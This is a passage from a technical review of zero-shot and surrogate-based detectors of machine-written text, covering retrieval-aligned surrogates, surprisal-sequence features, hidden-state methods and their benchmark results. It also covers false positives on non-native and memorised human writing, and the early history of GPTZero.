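DALD also did worse with Fast-DetectGPT in this test than in its developers' experiments. On GPT-4's text it scored 0.899, about the same as unaltered GPT-J and GPT-Neo, while the original paper reports 0.979 to 0.998 on the same three kinds of text. Wong and colleagues used the surrogate that DALD's developers released, with an unaltered Llama 2 supplying the alternative tokens. Using Llama 2 this way, or combining the datasets differently, might explain part of the gap.

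### Results on DetectRL

For DetectRL, a benchmark that contains deliberately altered text, the researchers built the store from the benchmark's training texts. When the stored and tested texts came from the same source model, Binoculars' average AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.998 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.596 to 0.989. Unaltered surrogates had often ranked Claude Instant's text as more human than human writing. AUROC on that text rose from 0.552 to 0.999 with Binoculars and from 0.300 to 0.988 with Fast-DetectGPT.

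These near-perfect results come from favourable conditions. The stored texts had the same subjects, prompts and types of alteration as the test texts, and a teacher would not have stored texts so similar to a student's essay.

A harder test used a store from one model to detect text by another. For Binoculars with kNNProxy, the F1 scores were:

| Store | GPT-3.5 Turbo text | Claude Instant text | PaLM 2 text | Llama-2-70B text |
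|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.679 | 0.966 | 0.981 |
| Claude Instant | 0.954 | – | 0.962 | 0.979 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.965 | 0.712 | – | 0.982 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.971 | 0.759 | 0.965 | – |

With kNNProxy, the average rose from 0.737 to 0.906 for Binoculars and from 0.332 to 0.783 for Fast-DetectGPT. Part of these gains may come from the thresholds. The researchers used a single threshold for kNNProxy across all models and topics, whereas each unaltered detector had to carry over a threshold from one source model, which sometimes worked very badly for Fast-DetectGPT.

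In three of the four columns, the scores barely change with the store, so almost any chatbot text would work for those models. The exception is Claude Instant. Stores from other models raised the scores on its text above the 0.30 to 0.40 that unaltered Binoculars had reached, but they stayed well below the scores for the other models. Some of the information a surrogate needs to recognise Claude Instant's text seems to be specific to that model.

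Results were similar across topics, and Binoculars' average F1 rose from 0.774 to 0.909. The researchers also built a router that compares a passage with sample sentences and picks the store for the most similar topic. When the correct topic was unavailable, the router's choice gave an F1 of 0.911, almost the same as the 0.909 average for single stores.

### Matching one source or learning chatbot style

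An attribution test provides the strongest evidence that stored text carries information about a specific source. Wong and colleagues built one store for each of DetectRL's four models, scored each machine text with all four stores and picked the store that made the text most probable. This identified the correct model 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Retrieval therefore moves a surrogate towards particular models, at least on text like that in the store.

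Detection does not seem to need much of that specificity. In an ablation, the researchers varied the model whose text filled the store and tested the detector on five closed chatbots:

| Chatbot tested | Claude store | PaLM store | Llama store | GPT-3.5 store | GPT-4 store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.943 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| GPT-4 | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
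| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.857 | 0.888 |
| Average | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.933 | 0.953 |

The GPT-4 store worked best for every chatbot, including GPT-3.5 and both Claude models, and the Claude store was worst or tied for worst, even on Claude's own family. The researchers attribute this to the higher quality of GPT-4's text. The stores may also have differed in size and type of writing, and if the Claude text came from DetectRL, Claude Instant wrote it, an older and weaker model than Claude 3. Still, if closeness to the source mattered most, the Claude store should have ranked higher on Claude 3.

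The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of store. With GPT-4's text in the store, the average AUROC was 0.953 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, 0.941 for GPT-Neo-2.7B, 0.924 for Llama-2-7B, 0.913 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.836 for the untuned Falcon-7B. If retrieval had brought all five surrogates close to the same source, their results should have been more similar.

Another set of ablations separates retrieval from clipping, though only partly:

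| Setting | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No retrieval, no clipping | 0.810 |
| Retrieval, no clipping | 0.911 |
| Retrieval, floor of −7.5 | 0.943 |
| Retrieval, floor of −5 | 0.916 |

Retrieval brought the larger gain, but clipping added 0.032 without using any information about the source. The results don't include clipping without retrieval. Binoculars gained only 0.016 on Mix8, so clipping alone could in principle account for all of that gain.

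*DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a further test, on medical and legal text, of whether a surrogate's tuning data has to match the text it scores. The method fine-tunes a surrogate on answers by a larger "teacher" model such as DeepSeek-R1, then divides an entropy score from the tuned surrogate by a cross-entropy between the tuned and untuned versions. The surrogate tuned on medical answers had AUROCs of at least 0.985 on legal text by GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, while Binoculars ranged from 0.385 to 0.999 on the same texts. The tuning data differed from the test text in subject and, in most cases, in source. However, some of the advantage over Binoculars may come from the new score rather than the tuning, because the two methods differ in both.

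### Training a surrogate to separate instead of to match

If separation is the goal, a developer can train the surrogate for it directly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate Before Detect*, did this with GPT-Neo and 500 human texts, each paired with a version polished by GPT-3.5. Their training raises the probability of the polished version relative to that of the human original, where DALD would train on the machine text alone. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on new polished texts, using Fast-DetectGPT's score throughout:

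| Training | Polished by GPT-3.5 | Polished by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, three times the data | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Preference for the polished version | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which DALD uses, made detection worse. The conflict with DALD's results may come from the surrogate, since GPT-Neo also gained little from DALD, or from the task. A polished text keeps much of its author's wording, so a surrogate that learns to predict it also learns to predict human phrasing. Comparing the polished text directly with the original removes the wording they share. Although all the training examples came from GPT-3.5, the average AUROC on text polished by four open models also rose, from 0.826 to 0.955.

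*DetectAnyLLM* argues that imitating the source is the wrong goal. Its method trains the surrogate to give human texts a curvature near 0 and machine texts a curvature near a large target, such as 100. With GPT-Neo and the same 500 pairs, its AUROC was 0.953 on text that 17 models generated from an opening, compared with 0.860 for the preference method and 0.777 for unaltered surrogates. On polished text, the AUROCs were 0.930, 0.789 and 0.572, respectively.

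The preference method in *DetectAnyLLM* includes a penalty that keeps the surrogate close to the original GPT-Neo. Strengthening this penalty lowered the AUROC on polished text from 0.789 to 0.648, which shows that the surrogate has to change. *DetectAnyLLM* treats this result as evidence against imitating a language model, but the experiment didn't test whether the surrogate should resemble the source, GPT-3.5.

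The trained surrogate separated machine text from human text far better than the unaltered surrogates did, though it was nothing like a faithful copy of a chatbot. On new polished texts, it gave machine versions an average curvature of 39 and human texts an average of 5. In the experiments by Bao and colleagues, machine text scored by its own source averaged around 3, so a faithful copy would not give scores near 39.

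### Whether an aligned detector is still zero-shot

Papers classify these methods differently. Wong and colleagues group kNNProxy and DALD with zero-shot detectors and describe kNNProxy as training-free because it changes no weights. *DivScore* calls its method zero-shot because it needs no human-labelled text. *DetectAnyLLM* classifies detectors with fine-tuned surrogates as training-based.

The preference method and *DetectAnyLLM*'s own method train on labelled human and machine texts, so they are clearly not zero-shot. DALD and kNNProxy are harder to classify because they use only machine text, but someone must first collect text known to come from a chatbot. Having this text is as much an advantage for kNNProxy as for DALD, even though kNNProxy keeps its examples in a store instead of in the surrogate's weights.

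The label matters because it determines which comparisons are fair. The trained detectors that Zeng and colleagues compared with DALD were OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-2 text, which had not been trained on chatbot output. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same 5,000 replies and a similar number of human texts.

Aligned detectors also need a new threshold each time the surrogate or the store changes, and setting one requires some human writing. A log-likelihood threshold of −2.8 would have flagged both answers about health care in Kenya before retrieval and neither afterwards.

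## Detectors that learn from a surrogate's token scores

Some methods leave the surrogate unchanged and use example texts to learn what its scores look like on human and machine text, whereas alignment uses the examples to change the surrogate. Ghostbuster, an early one built by Verma and colleagues in 2023, detected ChatGPT's text with features made from the probabilities of several weaker models. If such methods work, even a weak surrogate's scores must contain information that a plain average discards.

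### Counting transitions between surprisals

Log-likelihood ignores the order in which surprising and predictable tokens appear. SurpMark, the method that *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* presents, uses only that order:

1. Collect reference texts, 300 human and 300 machine in the main tests. The source model writes the machine texts by continuing the first 30 tokens of the human ones.
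2. Compute every token's surprisal under the surrogate, which is GPT-2 Large by default.
3. Cut the range of surprisals into a few states, such as "predictable" and "highly surprising". A clustering algorithm picks the boundaries, and six or seven states generally worked best.
4. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into one table of transition probabilities for each reference.
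5. Build the same kind of table for the suspect passage and compare it with both references.

The comparison uses a generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from a weighted average of the two. With A for a reference table, B for the passage's table and α for the reference's length divided by the passage's:

M = (α·A + B) / (1 + α)

GJS(A, B) = [α · KL(A‖M) + KL(B‖M)] / (1 + α)

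score = GJS(machine reference, passage) − GJS(human reference, passage)

A low score means the passage is closer to the machine reference. Up to a constant factor, the score is a log-likelihood ratio that measures how much better the passage's transitions fit a chain shared with the human reference than a chain shared with the machine reference.

Here is an invented example with two states:

| Transition | Machine reference | Human reference | Passage |
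|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising to predictable | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Predictable to surprising | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In all three columns, a quarter of the tokens are surprising. If predictable tokens average 1 nat and surprising ones 5, all three texts average 2 nats and so have the same average log-likelihood, but their transitions differ. With α = 1 and each row weighted by how often its starting state occurs, the passage's divergence is 0.001 from the machine reference and 0.013 from the human one. The score is −0.012, so the passage looks machine-written. Real chatbot text also returned to predictable tokens more quickly after a surprise and moved more often from a predictable token to a surprising one, though both tendencies were milder.

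Using more states preserves more detail but leaves fewer examples of each transition. The number of states that best balances these two effects is proportional to the fifth root of the amount of reference text, so doubling it requires 32 times as much text. Tables that used more than one previous token lowered the AUROC because there was too little data to fill them.

On text from three closed models, with GPT-2 Large as the surrogate, the average AUROCs over news, stories and Wikipedia passages were:

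| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.565 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.725 | 0.683 | 0.434 |
| Binoculars | 0.745 | 0.711 | 0.497 |
| R-Detect | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.678 |
| SurpMark, seven states | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.813 |

The GPT-5-chat result is good evidence that averaging surprisals discards useful information. Likelihood under GPT-2 Large was at chance, but the order of the same surprisals gave an AUROC of 0.81. Part of the gain may come from using reference texts, since R-Detect, which also compares a passage with human and machine references, was second best on GPT-5-chat. GPT-2 Large also puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.70 on GPT-5-chat's stories with Qwen-3-32B, although SurpMark scored 0.82 on them with the much smaller GPT-2 Large. On nine open models, SurpMark averaged 0.912, slightly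 ahead of the best existing method at 0.900.

The machine references in these tests came from the model under test, which gives SurpMark information that someone checking an essay usually lacks. On DetectRL, the benchmark with deliberately altered text, the researchers also tried references from a different kind of writing. This lowered the average AUROC only from 0.861 to 0.842 and slightly raised recall at a 5% false positive rate. But the references still came from the same group of models.

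### Smoothing scores across neighbouring tokens

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, correct each token's score with the help of its neighbours before averaging. They found that adjacent tokens have more similar scores than distant ones, and that scores fluctuate most at the start of a text. Their Markov-informed calibration first converts each token's score into a probability, Q, that the token is machine-written. It then repeatedly pulls each token towards its neighbours. In the simplest case, with one weight w throughout, each update is:

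new log-odds of token t = old log-odds of token t + 2w · Σⱼ β(j) · (2Qⱼ − 1)

The sum covers the tokens on either side. The factor β(j) is close to 0 for the first tokens and close to 1 later, so the unstable opening has little influence. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.3 and both neighbours have 0.8. With w = 0.5 and β = 1, its log-odds rise by 1.2, from −0.85 to 0.35, and its probability becomes 0.59.

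The full method learns four weights instead of one, because human-looking and machine-looking neighbours may need different weights. Training them requires labelled human and machine texts. Wu and colleagues learned the weights from one source model's text and tested them on text from the others. The table gives the average AUROCs on those other sources. The essays come from the Ghostbuster project and include text by ChatGPT, Claude and three other models. DetectRL supplied text by ChatGPT and Google's PaLM.

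| Underlying score | Essays, before and after | DetectRL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.962 → 0.976 | 0.690 → 0.775 |
| Entropy | 0.859 → 0.901 | 0.619 → 0.655 |
| DetectGPT | 0.427 → 0.913 | 0.467 → 0.700 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.700 → 0.785 | 0.576 → 0.592 |

Calibration helped every score on average. DetectGPT's large gain on essays is less impressive because it started far below the 0.82 that Bao and colleagues found on ChatGPT text. Fast-DetectGPT did not improve consistently, and its AUROC on Claude's essays fell from 0.753 to 0.593. Likelihood improved more at a strict threshold. Wu and colleagues report that its recall on the essays rose from 52% to 78% at a 1% false positive rate.

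Most of the likelihood score's improvement came from giving less weight to the opening tokens, rather than from smoothing. A surrogate that does not see the chatbot's prompt has the least context at the start of a passage, so its errors should be especially large there. The weights follow a fixed curve with one setting, so much of the improvement comes from a better way of averaging the token scores.

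Smoothing may also use the pattern that SurpMark counts. It pulls an isolated surprising token towards its predictable neighbours, which makes the passage look more machine-like, while adjacent surprising tokens reinforce one another and still look human. With four weights, smoothing has less room to memorise one source than a small neural network does. Such a network, trained to correct the same scores, sometimes did as well as smoothing on the model it had learned from but much worse on other models.

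### Learning a function of the log probability

Fast-DetectGPT compares the log probability of each token with the average over its alternatives. *AdaDetectGPT* first passes every log probability through a learned function, w, and then makes the same comparison:

score(x) = Σₜ [w(log q(xₜ)) − average of w(log q) over alternatives] / √(sum of the variances)

The paper uses a language of two tokens, 1 and 0, to illustrate why this can help. Suppose a machine picks 1 with probability 0.51 and people pick it with probability 0.80. The two log probabilities under the machine's model are almost equal (−0.67 for 1 and −0.71 for 0), so the average log probability of human and machine text differs by only 0.012. A function that maps −0.67 to 1 and −0.71 to 0 raises the difference to 0.29.

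The method builds w from smooth curve segments and finds the best combination by solving a small system of linear equations. Training needs human texts but no machine texts, because it uses the scoring model's own predictions instead. When the scoring model is a surrogate, training therefore fits w to how people's writing differs from the surrogate's, not from the chatbot's.

Its statistical guarantees come from a central limit theorem for sequences. If the scoring model wrote the text by sampling from its own distribution, the score of a long passage approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A threshold of −1.645 would then miss about 5% of machine texts. The proof includes error terms that shrink as passages get longer, provided the variance of the scores stabilizes. A second result is that, with enough human training texts, the false positive rate approaches that of the best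 function of this type, which may not be low.

The researchers prove these guarantees only for white-box detection. With a surrogate, each token adds an error to the expected score, and the total error grows with the square root of the passage's length. In the earlier invented example, a 100-token passage from Chatbot A would have an expected Fast-DetectGPT score of 6 instead of 0, which would not hurt detection. Passages of the same length from Chatbot B would average about −16, and the detector would miss nearly all of them.

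In the black-box test with the Gemma pair, the AUROCs were as follows, with the change from ordinary Fast-DetectGPT in brackets:

| Source | News | Stories | Reviews | Essays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.907 (+0.002) | 0.961 (+0.002) | 0.983 (−0.002) | 0.984 (+0.004) | 0.959 (+0.002) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.918 (+0.016) | 0.940 (+0.004) | 0.973 (−0.004) | 0.961 (+0.000) | 0.948 (+0.004) |

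These gains are too small to matter much in practice. The paper reports improvements of up to 37% in white-box tests and 20% on these chatbots, but it measures them as shares of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC, so an increase from 0.980 to 0.984 counts as 20%. In white-box tests on three datasets, the average AUROC rose by about 0.03, so the learned function helped more when the scoring model had also generated the text.

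With surrogates, it also helped more when an attack had made the machine text less coherent. With GPT-J and GPT-Neo, it raised the average AUROC on such text from 0.863 to 0.902.

### Nine statistics of a surprisal sequence

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) trains a classifier on nine numbers that summarise a passage's surprisals. The method, DivEye, uses GPT-2 as its default surrogate. Four of the numbers are the mean, variance, asymmetry and weight of extremes of the surprisal distribution. Two describe the changes in surprisal from one token to the next, and three describe how those changes change. Basani and Chen expect surprisal to vary more in human text than in AI-generated text, because people mix routine phrases with unexpected ones.

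In a test that removed one feature at a time and retrained the classifier, dropping the mean surprisal lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, while dropping the entropy of the second-order changes lowered it by 0.026. Log-likelihood and perplexity are both based on the mean, so the result is further evidence that the average is not the most useful part of a surrogate's scores. It does not prove that the mean is uninformative, because the other features partly duplicate it.

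One feature, the average change in surprisal between successive tokens, does not measure rhythm. It equals the last token's surprisal minus the first token's, divided by the number of steps, so the surprisals in between do not affect it. Removing this feature still lowered performance by 0.006, perhaps because it indirectly reflects a text's length or whether the text stops in the middle of a sentence.

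MAGE, a benchmark with many source models and kinds of writing, allows a comparison of surrogates with and without the learned features. On its broadest test, the AUROCs were:

| Surrogate | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | DivEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

With GPT-2, DivEye's features and labelled examples together added 0.19 to Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC. Replacing GPT-2 with a far stronger model added 0.03 to DivEye's AUROC. On text from five commercial models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, DivEye scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on essays, between 0.84 and 0.92 on reviews and between 0.75 and 0.96 on computer code.

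Basani and Chen also tested DivEye on checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 and found the post-trained versions easier to detect than the base model. Miao and colleagues had likewise found Vicuna easier to detect than Llama 2. Tuning seems to leave a pattern in the sequence of surprisals as well as in their average.

### Reading the surrogate's hidden states

Token probabilities are the surrogate's final output. The hidden states in its earlier layers may contain information that the probabilities lose. *RepreGuard* uses them as follows:

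1. Run pairs of human and machine texts through the surrogate and record the hidden states.
2. Subtract the human states from the machine states in each pair.
3. In every layer, find the main direction along which these differences vary.
4. Score a new passage by how far its hidden states point in those directions, averaged over tokens and layers.

*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) also alters the surrogate's hidden states while it reads the text. It keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and adds the same learned vector to every token's state in a middle layer. The vector is trained so that the final states of human and machine texts point in two clearly different directions, and the detector scores a passage by which direction its final state is closer to.

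The two studies compared surrogates on DetectRL. *RepreGuard* calls its figures AUROCs, but they are probably accuracies. Its figure for Binoculars on ChatGPT text varies from 0.92 to 0.99 with the texts used to set the threshold, and an AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The results in the table are therefore comparable within each column but not between them:

| Surrogate | RepreGuard | Steer-to-Detect, AUROC |
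|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.941 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.934 | – |
| Gemma-2B, tuned | 0.928 | – |
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.869 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.849 | 0.685 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.805 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.775 | – |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.497 | 0.824 |

A surrogate's size and its performance with the older methods don't predict how well it works here. GPT-Neo, often the best scorer for Fast-DetectGPT, performed at chance in RepreGuard, while Phi-2, the worst open scorer in *Glimpse*, was among the best. Liang and Li still got 0.824 from GPT-Neo's hidden states, so those states carried some information. Falcon-7B went from mediocre to nearly perfect. Liang and Li sensibly recommend choosing the surrogate on a small set of labelled texts.

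Their false positive guarantee is more useful with a surrogate than AdaDetectGPT's, because it relies on human texts and doesn't require the scoring model to be the one that generated the text. They set the threshold on a separate sample of human writing. If future human texts come from the same distribution, the actual false positive rate will be close to the target with high probability. The bound is loose. With 1,000 texts, a target of 1% and 95% confidence, it allows an actual rate of up to 5.4%, while the rates they measured on four test sets were between 0.8% and 1.3%.

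### Results on sources absent from training

Liang and Li trained each detector on one of DetectRL's four source models and tested it on the others. All the surrogate methods used Llama-3.1-8B, and Binoculars and IRM need its tuned version too. IRM is a zero-shot score that compares the probabilities of a tuned model and its untuned original. RoBERTa is a classifier that learns from the text directly, without a surrogate's scores. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate. For the trained detectors, each figure averages the three runs in which the tested source was absent from training:

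| Method | Labelled examples | ChatGPT | Llama-2-70B | PaLM | Claude Instant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | no | 73% | 80% | 69% | 6% | 57% |
| Binoculars | no | 91% | 97% | 91% | 38% | 79% |
| IRM | no | 91% | 98% | 91% | 69% | 87% |
| RoBERTa | yes | 71% | 61% | 56% | 89% | 69% |
| RepreGuard | yes | 100% | 99% | 78% | 79% | 89% |
| Steer-to-Detect | yes | 100% | 100% | 93% | 90% | 96% |

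Training on labelled examples alone did not transfer reliably. RoBERTa detected nearly all the generated text when trained on PaLM's output, but only 14% to 27% of the other models' text when trained on Claude Instant's. The two methods that use a surrogate's hidden states were much more consistent. IRM came within two points of RepreGuard without using any labels, so a better score could therefore provide most of the improvement over plain likelihood.

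RepreGuard's own experiments suggest that the surrogate mainly reduces the number of labelled examples a detector needs. With 16 training examples, RepreGuard scored 0.90 on average and a RoBERTa classifier scored 0.56, barely above chance. With 1,024, they scored 0.95 and 0.92.

A detector trained on a large labelled collection may not need a surrogate. On MAGE, a fine-tuned Longformer, another classifier that reads the text directly, had an AUROC of 0.95 on text from a model not seen in training, compared with 0.86 for DivEye and 0.54 for Fast-DetectGPT. DivEye did better than Longformer on an unfamiliar kind of writing (0.975 compared with 0.93) and on paraphrased text (0.87 compared with 0.75). DivEye's nine statistics contain no words, so a classifier trained on them cannot learn the vocabulary of one subject.

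Results on DetectRL overstate how well detectors transfer, because the training and test texts share the same four kinds of writing even when the source models differ. When Liang and Li trained their detector on DetectRL and tested it on 256-token passages from three other benchmarks, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 and caught 61% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. With 1,024-token passages, the AUROC rose to 0.99 and the share caught rose to 96%. On a larger mix from the same benchmarks, with more than 21,000 human texts, Steer-to-Detect caught 39% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and RepreGuard caught 14%.

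## Errors on human writing and experience with deployed detectors

A threshold on a surrogate's score works only if human writing is less predictable to the surrogate than machine writing. Some people write very predictably, so a detector that relies on the score will tend to flag their writing repeatedly.

### Essays by non-native English writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven widely used detectors in March 2023, most of them built on GPT-2. They used 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and all dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT. The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with word choices more like a native speaker's, and the American essays with simpler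 ones.

| Essays | Share flagged, average of seven detectors |
|---|---|
| TOEFL, original | 61.22% |
| TOEFL, wording enriched by ChatGPT | 11.77% |
| American, original | 5.19% |
| American, wording simplified by ChatGPT | 56.65% |

Of the 91 original TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If the detectors had made their errors independently, about three essays at most would have been flagged by all seven. A second opinion from another detector therefore gives a wrongly accused student little protection.

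Liang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Enriching the wording raised perplexity and simplifying it lowered perplexity. The researchers conclude that the detectors penalise writers with a limited range of expression.

ChatGPT had edited the rewritten essays, so flagging one is not clearly an error. This weakens the result for the simplified American essays, because some detectors may have picked up ChatGPT's editing. It also makes the result for the enriched essays more striking, because the detectors flagged the edited versions far less often than the human originals.

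The two groups of students also differed in age and in what they wrote. People preparing for an exam often learn stock phrases and a standard essay plan, which could explain part of the gap. Liang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-native English-speaking countries had lower perplexity (p = 0.035). Liang and colleagues describe their tests as one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07, so this is weak evidence that the effect extends to professional scientific writing.

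### Why later tests found less bias

A systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, found a gap of similar size in six experiments. The median false positive rate was 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers. Other tests found little or no bias.

Researchers at ETS, the organisation behind the GRE graduate admissions test, built detectors for GRE essays written by ChatGPT. The detectors were close to 100% accurate, and the researchers found no sign that they disadvantaged non-native speakers. Detectors made for one exam can learn what ordinary non-native writing for that exam looks like, an advantage off-the-shelf products lack.

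Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where non-native speakers get help with academic writing. It wrongly flagged 0.33% of them as machine-generated. The rate was the same for grammar-corrected versions, and the distribution of scores barely changed. But Liang and colleagues had changed vocabulary instead, which affects perplexity more directly than grammar does. Hans and colleagues also did not report results for a matched set of essays by native speakers.

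Binoculars has a theoretical advantage on text by non-native speakers, because simple writing lowers both parts of its ratio. Kempton and colleagues also studied bias against non-native speakers and report that TempTest did at least about as well as other leading detectors. That comparison would hold even if all of the detectors were somewhat biased.

Two replies concern commercial products. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism checks, analyzed documents of at least 300 words and found no significant bias in its own detector on submissions that met its minimum length. According to *GPTZero AI Detector Review for 2026*, GPTZero added a correction for non-native writing and reran the 91 TOEFL essays in late 2023, misclassifying only one. By then the essays were public and well known, so this result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on new ones.

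The conflicting results have several plausible causes. Detectors differ even on the same essays. Hans and colleagues report that false positive rates ranged from 48% to 76% across the commercial detectors that Liang and colleagues tested. The threshold also matters, because a detector that flags almost nothing will look unbiased. A low false positive rate on non-native writing therefore means little without the recall at the same threshold. Finally, writers have less room to vary their wording in a short timed exam answer than in a long essay revised at home.

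### Memorised text

A text is also predictable to a surrogate that memorised it in training, which is why Binoculars misclassified the US Constitution as machine-written. Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous human texts, and the Constitution was one of three that fell below the threshold of 0.901. The other two were Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech at 0.81 and an excerpt from the *Cosmos* series at 0.85.

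A text can be famous without being predictable. The first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* had a perplexity of 15, compared with 2 for the Constitution, and a score of 0.99, well on the human side. The *Cosmos* excerpt had a perplexity of 11, so the surrogate had not memorised it word for word. Its score was low because the surrogate's expected perplexity for that kind of passage was even higher.

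Hans and colleagues point out that a language model is likely to produce text it has memorised, even though a person wrote it. Flagging such text may be acceptable in a search for plagiarism, but it is a mistake when the goal is to remove machine-written text from a training set.

Quotations affect perplexity more than they affect Binoculars scores. Suppose a 300-token essay has an average surprisal of 2.6 and a log cross-perplexity of 2.7. Its perplexity is 13.5 and its Binoculars score is 0.963. If the writer replaces 60 tokens with a passage from the Constitution that is as predictable as it was in the test, perplexity falls to 9.1, but the Binoculars score falls only to 0.948 because the quotation contributes little to either sum.

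### Technical prose and recent events

Detectors made few errors on news writing in one large test, even though such writing is formal and follows conventions. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) ran detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017. Binoculars classified 99.96% correctly, GPTZero 99.88% and Fast-DetectGPT 97.03%, so they wrongly flagged roughly 7, 20 and 500 articles as machine-written. Their thresholds may explain much of the gap between Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

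Detectors have been less accurate on technical writing. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company of the same name, tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on 1,000 human and 1,000 machine-written scientific abstracts. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.40, which means it tended to rank the human abstracts as more machine-like. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.53. On essays, Binoculars reached 0.84 and Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.73.

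*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* describes a test in which detectors gave human manuscripts an average 9.4% probability of being AI-generated. Only 0.4% of them received a probability of zero. Fully AI-generated manuscripts averaged 43.5%, but individual scores ranged from 12.0% to 99.9%, so a user could not safely treat such a score as the chance that a machine wrote the text.

Writing about recent events should cause the opposite error. If a politician or product became known after the surrogate's training ended, the surrogate will assign the name a low probability, which makes a human article look more human. The same happens with a chatbot's article if the chatbot has newer training data or can search the web. False positives and recall should therefore both fall as a surrogate ages. This follows from how the score works, not from an experiment, and the size of the effect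 is unclear.

Training data also complicates the measurement of false positives. Researchers often use human texts from before 2020 because no chatbot could have written them. A newer surrogate may have been trained on those texts, which would make them unusually predictable and inflate its false positive rate. If a commercial detector was trained on them as examples of human writing, its false positive rate would look too low.

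### GPTZero's first version

GPTZero, the best-known early detector for teachers, used a surrogate's perplexity directly. Edward Tian, then a student at Princeton, put it online on 2 January 2023. Michigan Public (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people tried it within a week and that the app crashed under the load, but Tian wrote in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that it had half a million users in the first week.

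The detector combined perplexity with a measure Tian called burstiness. He writes that text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not written by a human. Burstiness measured how much perplexity varied over the document, and The Daily Princetonian described it as a comparison of perplexity across sentences. Low values of both suggested that a machine had written the text.

For example, suppose the sentences of one text have perplexities of 40, 42, 38, 41 and 39, and those of another have 15, 90, 30, 45 and 20. Both average 40, but the standard deviation is 1.4 in the first and 27 in the second. A detector that uses burstiness would rate the first as more machine-like because its perplexity varies less. DivEye later used the same idea in a more detailed form.

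Tian describes the scoring model only as similar to models like ChatGPT. BestHub's *How a 22‑Year‑Old Built GPTZero to Spot AI‑Written Text* identifies it as GPT-2, which is plausible for a free tool at that time. If so, a cut-off of 85 looks high. The human answers in HC3 had a median perplexity of 44 under the smallest GPT-2, so the cut-off would have classified more than half of them as machine-written. GPTZero may have scored each sentence separately, which would raise perplexity by removing the context that makes words easier to predict.

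Early detectors performed poorly. *AI for scientific integrity* summarises a 2023 test on questions from 32 university courses, in which GPTZero missed 32% of ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI's text classifier missed 49%. After a paraphrasing tool reworded the answers, the detectors missed 95% and 98%, respectively. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023, citing low accuracy.

Hans and colleagues queried GPTZero in September 2023 and found that Binoculars caught more ChatGPT text than GPTZero did at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Tian says that GPTZero stopped using perplexity and burstiness that autumn and moved to deep learning.

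### How commercial detectors work now

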